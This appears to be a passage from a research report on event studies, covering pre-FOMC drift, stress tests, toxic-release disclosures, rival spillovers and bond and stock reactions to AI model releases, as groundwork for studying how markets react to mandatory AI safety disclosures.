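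The size of this rise is hard to explain because the committee's members do not discuss policy in public in the week before a meeting, so investors should learn little new in the final 24 hours. More than 80 percent of the market's return above Treasury bills over those 17 years came in the 24 hours before the meetings. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 24-hour returns had a standard deviation of 1.2 percent, which gives a study of 131 meetings a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 percent, well below the observed rise. From 1970 to 1993, when the committee did not announce its decisions and investors had to infer them from the Federal Reserve's trading, the equivalent difference was about 5 basis points and not statistically significant.

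Later studies have asked whether the rise survived its discovery. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve's chair began holding press conferences after some of the meetings. In an update on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, the large returns continued only before meetings with a press conference. Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert (2020), in *The Disappearing Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, then split those meetings in two, measuring from the market's opening on the day before the announcement:

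| Period | Meetings | Average return before the decision | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1994 to March 2011 | All 131 | 49 basis points | Lucca and Moench |
| April 2011 to December 2018 | 30 without a press conference | About zero | Kurov and colleagues |
| April 2011 to December 2015 | 20 with a press conference | 44 basis points | Kurov and colleagues |
| January 2016 to December 2019 | 20 with a press conference | 9 basis points | Kurov and colleagues |
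| September 1997 to August 2022 | All scheduled meetings | 37.5 basis points | Ai and colleagues |

The rise before press conferences lasted until the end of 2015. It should have faded soon after 2011 if traders had learned of the pattern and bought earlier to exploit it. Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert think it faded after 2015 because investors were less uncertain. The VIX, an index of the stock market volatility implied by option prices, averaged 17.7 before December 2015 and 14.7 afterward. When they added the VIX to their regression, the difference between the two periods was no longer significant.

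But twenty meetings are a small sample. If returns had stayed as volatile as they were before 2011, 20 meetings would be enough to reliably detect only an effect of about 0.75 percent or more, which is larger than the original rise. Returns did become less volatile, and a direct test rejects the hypothesis that the two periods are the same. I would still treat the disappearance as unproven, especially since Ai and colleagues found that returns on all announcement days averaged 16.33 basis points from January 2020 to August 2023, above the long-run figure.

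Bond prices also move before scheduled Federal Reserve announcements, but at a different time. Pan and Peng (2026), in *The Pre-FOMC Drift in Long-Term Treasury Bonds*, examined 250 announcements from September 1994 to December 2025. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by an average of 0.79 basis points on the day before the announcement, which means that their prices rose. The yield fell mostly while Asian and European markets were open, before the 24-hour window in which Lucca and Moench had found no movement in Treasury securities. The fall was significant only when newspapers were paying unusual attention to unemployment. Pan and Peng conclude that investors earn a reward for holding bonds through a period of uncertainty that ends before the decision.

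*The Creation and Resolution of Market Uncertainty* (Ederington and Lee, 1996) describes how scheduled releases affect the volatility traders expect. Options cost more when traders expect large price movements. Since traders know when a scheduled release is coming, option prices should already reflect the movement they expect it to cause, and expected volatility should fall once it is out. Traders can't prepare this way for an unscheduled release.

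### Trading before the news is out

The other explanation for early price movements is that some people learn the news first. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, looked for this in second-by-second prices of stock-index and Treasury futures from January 2008 to March 2014. Of the 30 US economic announcements they studied, 20 moved prices. Before nine of those 20, prices began moving in the direction the surprise would later justify about 30 minutes before the official release time. This early movement made up about 40 percent of the total price adjustment.

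They also asked the organizations how they kept their figures secret before release. Some posted the data on a website at the official time. Others gave the data early to journalists in a locked room, and a few sent the data to journalists electronically and asked them not to share it. Prices moved early more often when journalists had advance access, particularly when they received the data electronically. Prices also moved more before announcements from organizations outside the federal rules for sensitive statistics, which include private data providers.

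None of this proves that anyone leaked the figures, because a trader with good private data can forecast a release better than the published consensus. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues showed that such data do predict some surprises. The evidence on leaks from the Federal Reserve is also mixed. Neuhierl and Weber (2024) find in *Monetary Momentum* that returns before meetings predict the policy surprise that follows, as they would if someone had inside information. But Ai and colleagues point out that leaks should make prices more volatile, and prices are slightly less volatile than usual in the hours before announcements.

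AI developers have much weaker safeguards than a statistics agency, since outsiders who try a model before its launch may learn most of what the transparency report will contain. If the pattern in economic data holds for these reports, a study that measures price changes only from publication onward would miss a large part of the effect.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. It is more like a test for dangerous AI capabilities than a jobs report is, because an official body examines a particular company and names it when publishing an unwelcome result.

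US regulators published the first bank stress test results in May 2009, during the financial crisis. The tests covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, and regulators told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) found in an event study, *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need more capital but were surprised by the amounts. The larger a bank's capital gap was relative to what investors seemed to expect, the more negative its abnormal returns were.

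Once the Federal Reserve made the tests a regular event, average returns became less informative, because some banks do better than expected and others worse. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) therefore measured the size of abnormal returns regardless of direction. When the results came out, banks' share prices moved more than usual and investors traded more shares. The effects seemed larger at riskier banks and those with more debt. This is good evidence that investors learn something from routine tests, not only from one conducted in a panic. It can't show whether publication raised or lowered the value of banks as a group.

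Goldstein and Sapra (2014) reviewed the theory in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* and described several ways publication could do harm. Banks lend to each other partly as insurance against sudden shortages of cash, and the insurance works only while nobody knows which bank will need it. Once the weak banks are publicly identified, they may lose access to loans. Managers may also choose whatever raises the next test score, at the expense of the bank's long-term value. Investors may overreact to an official figure because each expects the others to act on it. Traders may stop doing their own research, which would leave regulators with less to learn from market prices. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner looked for a decline in private research and found no evidence of one.

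The second argument applies most directly to AI. A developer that must publish its safety test results has a reason to choose tests its models will pass. The argument about lending between banks has no obvious counterpart in AI, because AI developers do not insure each other.

The Federal Reserve used to keep much of its method for bank stress tests secret, partly so that banks could not tailor their portfolios to the test. Banking groups sued over this in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging results over two years, which would make capital requirements less volatile, and in October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and scenarios each year and taking public comment before using them. Analysts could then estimate much of the result before the official release. I would expect share prices to react less on results day and more when the scenarios come out.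 Since investors would have at least as much information as before, the smaller reaction on results day would be a sign that disclosure had improved.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The closest historical parallel to the AI disclosure laws may be a 1986 US law that required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Congress passed it two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. Like the AI laws, the 1986 law served the public rather than investors, and it required companies to reveal information without limiting what they did.

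*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies listed in the US Toxics Release Inventory had negative and statistically significant abnormal returns when the figures first came out. They lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the first day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

No analyst had published forecasts of toxic emissions, so Hamilton could not subtract an expected figure as Andersen and colleagues did. If investors had guessed correctly on average, good and bad surprises should have canceled out. A fall across the whole group suggests investors had underestimated either the pollution or what it would cost. But every company's figures came out together, so any other bad news that day for chemical and manufacturing companies would look like an effect of the inventory.

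Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the data came out went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This is the best evidence among these studies that a required disclosure can change a company's behavior through its share price, without a regulator ordering the change.

The result has other possible explanations. A company that began with unusually high emissions for its size probably had cheaper ways to reduce them and also surprised investors most. It may have faced more pressure from neighbors and local newspapers too. Konar and Cohen compare companies within industries, which removes only some of these differences. Managers responding to a share price may also cut the emissions the inventory covers while other pollution continues.

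### What safety frameworks and training summaries lack

The releases with the clearest effect on prices contained a number that investors could compare between companies or over time, such as pounds of a chemical, a bank's capital shortfall or a count of jobs. An AI safety framework is mostly prose about procedures, and each developer sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its own tests, so a reader can't easily rank two companies. Europe's training-data summaries are easier to compare because every provider fills in the same template. An analyst could count how many of the most-scraped web domains two developers share, or check whether a particular news site is on the list. But the amount of training data, which would be the best indicator of a model's scale, is reported only in broad bands.

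To predict which way a price should move, a researcher must know what investors expected, but prices can react without a published forecast, as they apparently did to the toxic emissions figures. For AI documents, researchers will have to infer investors' expectations from indirect evidence, such as the ratings a developer gave its previous model. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino did something similar when they estimated the capital gaps that investors expected. Researchers could instead follow Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner and test only for unusually large price movements, which would suit a set of launch reports that contains both good and bad news.

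Most of what a framework contains has little connection to profit. A stress-test result can force a bank to raise capital or limit its dividends, while a framework mainly records what a developer intends to do, and the state penalties for breaking it are tiny. The exception is a promise not to release a model above some level of risk. Such a promise could delay a model, so investors have a reason to care how close the next one is to that level. A training summary is more directly connected to profit because it may show copyright holders that a developer scraped their sites, which could lead to the costs of a lawsuit or a license. The toxic emissions figures similarly pointed to possible claims for damages.

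The frameworks are weakest on novelty. The major developers had already published them voluntarily, so the first mandatory versions mostly repeated information that investors had. The New York and Illinois versions will be much the same. The factory-orders result suggests that these repeats will have little effect and that only the changes should move prices. Training summaries are more novel, but a new model's summary comes out with the launch, when investors are more likely to trade on the model's benchmark scores and pricing.

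The best opportunity for an inventory-style study is August 2, 2027, the deadline for providers to publish summaries for models that were on the European market before August 2025. These summaries will not accompany a model launch, and several large companies may publish at about the same time. The models will be at least two years old by then, so the main news for investors will probably be legal. But providers can publish early and at any hour, which would give researchers the same problem they have with the German statistics.

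## How one company's news moves its rivals' share prices

When a company publishes news, its rivals' share prices often move too, in either direction. Suppose an AI developer reports unexpectedly high sales. If businesses everywhere are buying more AI, rivals' prices should also rise. This is a *contagion effect*, in which rivals' prices move the same way as the company's because the news, good or bad, concerns the whole industry. But if the new customers came from rivals, the rivals' prices should fall. This is a *competition effect*. Chinese developers' shares fell in this way after the release of Kimi K3, a competing model.

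### Two effects in one price

Most news has both effects, but a researcher sees only their sum:

rival's abnormal return = contagion effect + competition effect

If one of two equally valuable developers publishes news that raises the value of the whole industry by 3 percent and shifts 2 percent of value from the rival to the discloser, the discloser gains 3 + 2 = 5 percent and the rival gains 3 − 2 = 1 percent. A researcher who looked only at the rival might think the news barely affected it.

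A researcher can use both companies' returns to separate the contagion effect from the competition effect. If the discloser's shares rise 5 percent and the rival's rise 1 percent, half the sum of the returns is the contagion effect (3 percent) and half the difference is the competition effect (2 percent). This works only if the industry news affects both companies equally and the rest of the discloser's gain comes from the rival. A fine breaks the second condition because the money goes to the government, not the rival.

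The change in a rival's share price also depends on the rival's size. If $10 billion of value moves to a rival worth $100 billion, its shares rise 10 percent. If the rival is worth $4 trillion, its shares rise 0.25 percent, which is too small for a study of one event to detect.

### Earnings and bankruptcies

According to *Competitive Dynamics*, an online guide from EventStudyTools, research on these effects began with George Foster's 1981 study of earnings releases. Foster found that when a company reported earnings, its rivals' shares tended to move in the same direction as its own. The effect was stronger for rivals that earned more of their revenue in the same line of business.

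The effect also depends on what investors already know. *The association between predisclosure industry information and the information content* found weaker reactions to rivals' earnings in industries where trade associations and government agencies had already published informative figures. In AI, published benchmark scores may similarly weaken reactions to rivals' news.

Bankruptcies offer a stronger test because the news is so bad. Lang and Stulz found that a portfolio of the bankrupt company's competitors lost an average of 1 percent of its value (*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, 1992). Their sample was 58 bankruptcies between 1970 and 1989, all of companies with liabilities above $120 million, according to a literature review by Ray (*Essay I. Intra-Industry Contagion and Competitive Effects Associated With Corporate Liquidation Announcements*,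 1998).

The average hides large differences between industries, which Lang and Stulz traced to three features:

- **Similarity.** Competitors lost more where their shares had usually moved in step with the bankrupt company's. Investors can't observe every company's investments directly, so one failure makes them doubt similar companies.
- **Debt.** Competitors lost more in industries with heavy debt. If a business worth $100 million owes $80 million, a 5 percent fall in its value costs shareholders $5 million of their $20 million, or 25 percent.
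- **Concentration.** In industries with few competitors and little debt, the survivors gained, by about 2.2 percent according to EventStudyTools. A few survivors can divide the failed company's customers among themselves. Where there are many, competition removes most of the extra profit.

Few companies compete in frontier AI, which favors a competition effect, but their shares tend to move together, which favors contagion. The bankruptcy results therefore don't show which effect would be larger after an AI disclosure.

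Later studies disagree about how industry concentration affects rivals' share prices. Kim and Papaioannou (1994) dropped the $120 million threshold and found larger losses in industries with less competition, the reverse of Lang and Stulz's result. Akhigbe and Madura (1995) studied voluntary liquidations and found that rivals did better when the liquidating company had more monopoly power, which supports Lang and Stulz. Ray concluded from these studies that the competition effect was isolated and contagion was probably more widespread. But Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that airlines gained when another airline went bankrupt, while railroads lost when another railroad did. They attributed the difference to market structure.

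Contagion from a bankruptcy can cost competitors more in total than it costs the bankrupt company. Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija (1997) found that competitors together lost about $3.32 for every dollar the bankrupt company lost, according to EventStudyTools. A company has usually lost most of its value by the time it files for bankruptcy, so even a small percentage fall across its industry can easily be a larger dollar loss.

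Some of a rival's loss may come from money it lent to the failed company rather than from competition. Helwege and Zhang (2014), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, separated the two kinds of loss in 142 bankruptcies and 149 cases of severe distress at financial companies by measuring creditors' losses on their own and leaving creditors out of the group of rivals. Both groups lost value, though neither loss was exceptionally large. Rivals in the same place or line of business as the troubled company lost more than other rivals.

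AI companies have similar ties. Microsoft competes with OpenAI and owns a stake in it, so bad news about OpenAI could help Microsoft as a rival and hurt it as an owner. A study that treats Microsoft only as a rival would overstate contagion.

Less dramatic news moves rivals' share prices by less than 1 percent. Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro (2018), in *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices*, studied mass layoffs, which can be good news (lower costs) or bad news (falling sales). Rivals' shares rose 0.44 percent on average when a layoff was good news for the company announcing it, and fell 0.60 percent when it was bad news. The effect was concentrated in rivals with high growth opportunities, which most AI developers have.

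A study would need about 250 independent one-day events to reliably detect a 0.44 percent effect on a single rival's share price, assuming the residual volatility of 2.5 percent a day used earlier.

Safety disclosures may have even smaller effects. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival’s bankruptcy* (2023) reports that the bankrupt companies in Lang and Stulz's sample lost 21.7 percent of their share value, so their competitors' 1 percent loss was about one-twentieth as large. In the studies it lists, companies lost less than 1 percent after a product recall or data breach. If the same ratio held, their rivals' share prices would move by less than 0.05 percent, which no realistic study could detect. The ratio may well be higher for safety news, because a breach or a recall can change how customers see a whole category of product.

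### Drug approvals, trials and safety warnings

Drug companies are a useful comparison for AI developers because they race to develop similar products, and investors can judge who is ahead from trial results and regulators' decisions. *Technological races and stock market value* (Campart and Pfister, 2014) found that drug companies' shares lost value when rivals had technological or regulatory success. Companies leading a race also gained more from announcing a success than latecomers did.

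A success can also help rivals by showing that an approach works. On June 7, 2021, US regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, and Biogen's shares surged. Shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar treatment, rose too. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) write in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that investors thought the approval improved the prospects of competing drugs.

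*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Liu, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, found both effects in early-stage trials announced between 2022 and 2024. Over five days, companies developing a drug for the same condition had negative abnormal returns, while those with overlapping technology had positive ones. The result is preliminary, but it suggests distinguishing rivals that sell to the same customers from those that use the same methods. Frontier AI developers are rivals in both ways, so if one showed that a new training method worked, the others could lose customers to it but also learn that their own research was promising.

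Investors typically react far more to failed trials than to successful ones, according to EventStudyTools. Official safety warnings can also lower a company's share price. Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug* describes a working paper in which companies' shares fell 3 percent in the three days after a warning from the US Food and Drug Administration and 11 percent in five days, so measuring only the first three days would have missed most of the loss.

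Whether a company's safety problem helps its rivals depends partly on how customers respond. In September 1997, manufacturers withdrew two ingredients of the weight-loss combination fen-phen because of potentially fatal side effects. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* found that more patients quit the remaining drugs of that type, but overall use of those drugs rose. These findings do not show how rivals' share prices responded.

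Product recalls usually lower competitors' share prices slightly, according to studies that EventStudyTools summarizes. But competitors can gain if the hazard is severe or the company recalling the product responds passively. After the retailer Target's 2013 data breach, about 168 other retailers had significantly negative abnormal returns, and those most like Target lost most. An AI developer that disclosed a serious security failure might likewise lower the share prices of developers with similar systems.

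### When rivals are part of the benchmark

Researchers often use an industry index as the benchmark in an event study, assuming that the event did not move the index. That assumption fails when the index includes the disclosing company or rivals whose share prices responded to its news.

Suppose the disclosing company makes up a quarter of an index of AI shares. If its price falls 4 percent and no other share moves, the index falls 1 percent. A rival with a beta of 1 would be expected to fall 1 percent too, so its unchanged price gives it an abnormal return of +1 percent, and the study's results show a competition effect that does not exist. If the disclosing company's beta is also 1, its own abnormal return is −3 percent instead of −4.

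The same fault can hide contagion completely. In the example of two equal developers, the discloser gained 5 percent and the rival 1 percent. An index of the two rises 3 percent, so their abnormal returns are +2 and −2 percent. The rival appears to have lost value although it gained, and the 3 percent contagion effect disappears. When every company in an index has a beta of 1 against it, their abnormal returns, weighted by value, add up to zero, so the study can show only which companies did better or worse than the others.

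Johannesson and colleagues, consultants at the Brattle Group, describe how this distorts estimates in shareholder lawsuits. On July 23, 2020, Intel disclosed a long delay to its next generation of chip technology. Its shares fell sharply, and those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's gain from Intel's news would raise an index that includes AMD, so the predicted return for Intel would be too high and its loss would look larger than it was. In the Biogen case, Lilly's gain would raise the index and make Biogen's gain look smaller.

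They suggest several alternatives:

- **Leave affected companies out of the index.** In the example where only the discloser falls, an index of the other shares does not move, so the rival's abnormal return is correctly zero. The researcher has to decide who was affected, which can be hard. When Anthropic introduced an AI tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell, although none of them is a frontier developer.
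- **Use only a broad market index.** A company that makes up 5 percent of the market and falls 4 percent moves the index by just 0.2 percent. But the benchmark no longer removes ordinary industry news. If that news raises residual volatility from 2.0 to 2.5 percent a day, the minimum detectable effect for one event rises from 5.6 to 7.0 percent.
- **Predict the industry index too.** The researcher estimates how the index usually moves with the market, then uses its predicted return on the event day instead of its actual one. This removes the effect of the disclosure from the benchmark, but it also leaves any other industry news from that day in the result.
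- **Use prices from within the day.** This reduces noise, as it did for the economic releases, but it does not fix the benchmark, because rivals can respond almost at once, as AMD and Lilly did.

Johannesson and colleagues also mention building a different industry index. A researcher can repeat the analysis with several indexes and compare the results. If rivals seem to gain only when the index includes the company that disclosed the news, the gain is probably an error.

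### What rivals' prices can tell a regulator

After a safety disclosure, rivals' share prices can help a regulator judge whether investors see a problem with one company or with the industry. Each combination has a likely explanation and at least one alternative:

| Discloser | Rivals | Likely explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Investors expect regulation or lower demand for AI | Other bad news for the industry that day |
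| Falls | Little change | The fault is the discloser's own | Contagion and competition effects cancel out |
| Falls | Rise | Customers will move to rivals | The discloser is in the benchmark |
| Rises | Fall | The report shows a stronger model than investors expected | The discloser is in the benchmark |
| Rises | Rise | Investors expect more demand or less regulation | Other good news for the industry that day |

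*The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) shows how to separate the effect of expected regulation on share prices from the effect of lower demand. Just before the US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962, companies around the world recalled several dangerous drugs. Share prices fell for the manufacturers and for the industry as a whole. Sales of other drugs did not fall, which suggests that patients had not become afraid of medicines in general. European drug makers that did little business in the United States did not lose value, which suggests that investors had not learned that drugs were riskier than they thought. In the 1970s and 1980s, under the new rules, recalls lowered the share prices only of the companies that made the recalled drugs. Dranove and Olsen concluded that investors had treated the earlier recalls as a sign that stricter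 testing rules would raise costs.

A researcher could run similar tests after an AI safety disclosure, or on the sell-off of September 2026. If investors expected new US rules, the shares of frontier developers with a lot of US business should fall more than those of developers such as Zhipu that do most of their business in China. If investors expected lower demand, developers' later sales should be weaker. The comparison with Chinese companies is harder to interpret than the one with European drug makers, because rules that slowed US developers could help their Chinese competitors, whose shares might then rise.

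Price changes on a later date can also help test why rivals' shares moved. Eckbo (1983) studied about 100 mergers between competitors that US antitrust authorities challenged, according to EventStudyTools. Rivals gained about 2.45 percent when companies proposed the mergers. If this was because investors expected less competition and higher prices, rivals should have lost value when the government filed its complaint. They did not, so Eckbo rejected that explanation. Similarly, if AI shares fell because a safety disclosure made regulation more likely, they should recover some of the loss when regulation becomes less likely, such as when a bill fails.

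This check depends on choosing the right rivals. Klein (2020) studied 1,751 large US mergers since 1997 and identified competitors using a classification based on companies' own texts. Rivals gained about 1 percent, and the gains were strongly associated with concerns about market power, the explanation Eckbo had rejected.

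## How markets have reacted to new AI models

Developers release a new AI model every few weeks, so investors have had dozens of chances to react to news about AI. Price changes around these releases can show whether news about AI capability moves markets, but they can't show what a required disclosure would do, because developers chose whether and when to release each model.

### Government bond yields around 30 releases

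The most careful study, by Andrews and Farboodi, looks at US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently. Treasury bonds pay fixed sums, so their prices mostly reflect how investors value future money. Andrews and Farboodi reasoned that if investors believe AI will transform the economy, they should value distant payments differently, whoever makes them.

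In theory, news of AI progress should raise bond yields. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or doubt that they will be alive then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher return. Greater uncertainty about the future tends to lower yields, because people save more as a precaution.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell around these dates. The average fall exceeded 10 basis points for some bonds, measured from 30 trading days before the release, and yields stayed lower for the six weeks afterward. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond that makes one payment at the end by about 1 percent. Yields also fell on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments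 rise with consumer prices. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Andrews and Farboodi used the permutation and time-shift tests on windows of 15 and 30 trading days either side of each release. They reported results for twelve yields, and with that many a significant result in one or two could easily be luck, so they corrected the p-values for multiple testing. They also split the releases by the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved. The corrected p-values were:

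| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all 30 releases is weaker than a p-value of 0.039 suggests. Neither test is significant on the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer. Doubling the p-value to correct for choosing the better of two windows raises it to 0.078. The time-shift test also has to leave out the eight most recent releases.

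The split by forecast is more convincing. For the 17 releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of progress, the permutation test's p-value is still 0.014 after doubling. Another test compared how the releases ranked by the size of the forecast change with how they ranked by the size of the yield change. Over 15 days, the correlation was 0.59 for twenty-year Treasury yields, and the corrected p-value for the whole set of bonds was 0.003. Over 30 days, that p-value was 0.441, so the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

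Other news could have lowered yields at the same time. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1. Leaving out that release date or any other single one made little difference, but without certain pairs or trios of dates, the fall in yields was no longer statistically significant. The fall stayed significant for longer-term bonds after adding controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also stayed significant for those bonds when the fake dates used for comparison were days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences instead of ordinary days.

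### Why yields might have fallen

In a simple model where everyone shares the same prospects, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, meaning human extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. To explain the average fall, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be 1.47 or 2.93 points. These changes are implausibly large, given that US consumption normally grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, and Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions.

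A change in the probability of extreme outcomes does not fully explain how bond prices reacted. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But among bonds of nine years or more, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

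Economists have proposed several reasons why yields might fall while growth speeds up. Maresca (2026) argues that AI may shift wealth toward shareholders, so people who hold safe bonds expect to be poorer and save more. Caballero (2026) argues that the gains go to rich households, which save much of the money, partly in bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi could directly check only this third explanation. If investors had come to see US debt as safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price mostly did not move.

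None of these explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. The "bad" releases may only have been less good. In another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. This is weak evidence for that explanation, because nearly all of the movement came in 2022 and 2023, after which the forecast stayed above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

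### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that study are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed models and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All were released between late 2022 and 2025.

By 15 trading days after the release of a closed model, thirty-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than the trend implied, with p-values of 0.01 or below. By the same point after an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. The gap of 27 to 30 basis points is the most reliable result. In some tests, the rise after open releases is hard to distinguish from the trend. When all 47 models were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

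According to Björkegren, the falls that Andrews and Farboodi first reported would together have lowered long-term yields by about 1.5 percentage points, a puzzlingly large amount when yields averaged about 4.25 percent. If open releases push yields back up, the total fall is much smaller.

The two studies disagree about which differences between releases affect market reactions. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Nor did reactions in that study differ meaningfully by a model's test scores, its distance from the best model available or, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, the developers of two leading open-weight families. Björkegren's list also includes Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from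 Google and OpenAI, and it ends earlier. With so few events, a difference could appear in one sample of releases and not in another.

Nobody has a good explanation for why open models would raise yields. Björkegren suggests that they may lead more companies to borrow and invest, since any firm can build on an open model, whereas the largest technology companies can pay for their own investments with cash.

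### Which shares gain when a model comes out

The bond results are of little use for judging the value of any one company. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 and at Nvidia, whose chips several of the developers use, and found no reaction beyond brief movements early in the window. This is weak evidence of no effect, because with 30 releases, a window of 61 trading days and the residual volatility of 2.5 percent a day used earlier, the minimum detectable effect is about 10 percent.

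Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used shorter windows and compared companies with each other. They measured AI consumption by the weekly growth in usage, spending and users on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They then estimated how closely each US share's price had followed this measure over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the fifth of companies whose shares had followed it most closely with the fifth whose shares had followed it least.

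The table shows the difference between the two groups' returns around each release, in percent over the whole window, with t-values in brackets. Day 0 is the release date. The adjusted figures exclude the part of the difference due to standard influences on share prices, such as company size and recent price trends.

| Window | 29 frontier releases | 29 frontier, adjusted | 36 other releases | 36 other, adjusted |
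|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −1 to +1 | 1.13 (2.59) | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.46 (1.49) | 0.28 (1.19) |
| Day 0 to +1 | 0.70 (1.95) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.38 (1.58) | 0.15 (0.86) |
| Day 0 to +5 | 1.73 (3.31) | 0.93 (1.80) | 0.98 (2.60) | 0.25 (0.72) |

When a new AI model was released, companies whose shares follow AI use gained more than other companies, and the gap was wider when the model came from a leading developer. After the full adjustment, no result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (1.96). The same companies also did better by 0.343 percent a week in weeks without a frontier release, so about 0.4 points of the unadjusted 1.73-point gap would probably have occurred without a release.

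Researchers disagree about which companies are frontier developers. Borri and colleagues count Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and put xAI's Grok models among the "other" releases, while Andrews and Farboodi treat xAI as one of the four leading developers. A company can also be highly exposed without making AI. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which helps the makers of mobile apps sell advertising, and the average exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero. The study therefore shows that releases change investors' views of who will benefit from AI, but it can't show how one developer's release affects another.

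News about a specific use of AI can hit particular companies harder. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, examined Anthropic's announcements in early 2026 that its software could modernize old computer systems, including those written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language that many banks still use. He compared seven software companies with two groups: eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing such systems, such as IBM and Accenture, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use them. Over three days around February 24, 2026, shares of the maintenance companies lost 6.39 percent relative to the software companies (standard error 1.40 points), and shares of the financial companies lost 2.61 percent (0.57 points).

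The first loss makes sense, since cheaper modernization threatens the maintenance business. The second is odd, because banks should gain if replacing their old systems costs less. Financial shares may have fallen that week for another reason, or the software companies in the benchmark may have risen. Gong, who calls the analysis exploratory, chose February 24 as his main date partly because it separated the groups most sharply. Choosing a date this way tends to exaggerate an effect.

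### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two releases by Chinese developers came with large market falls. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Both models were close to the best available on standard tests. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* *and Kimi K3*, compared the returns:

| | R1: January 24 to 27, 2025 | K3: July 15 to 17, 2026 |
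|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

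The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but chipmakers' shares fell most in the first case and those of two Chinese developers fell most in the second. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned about cost from each release.

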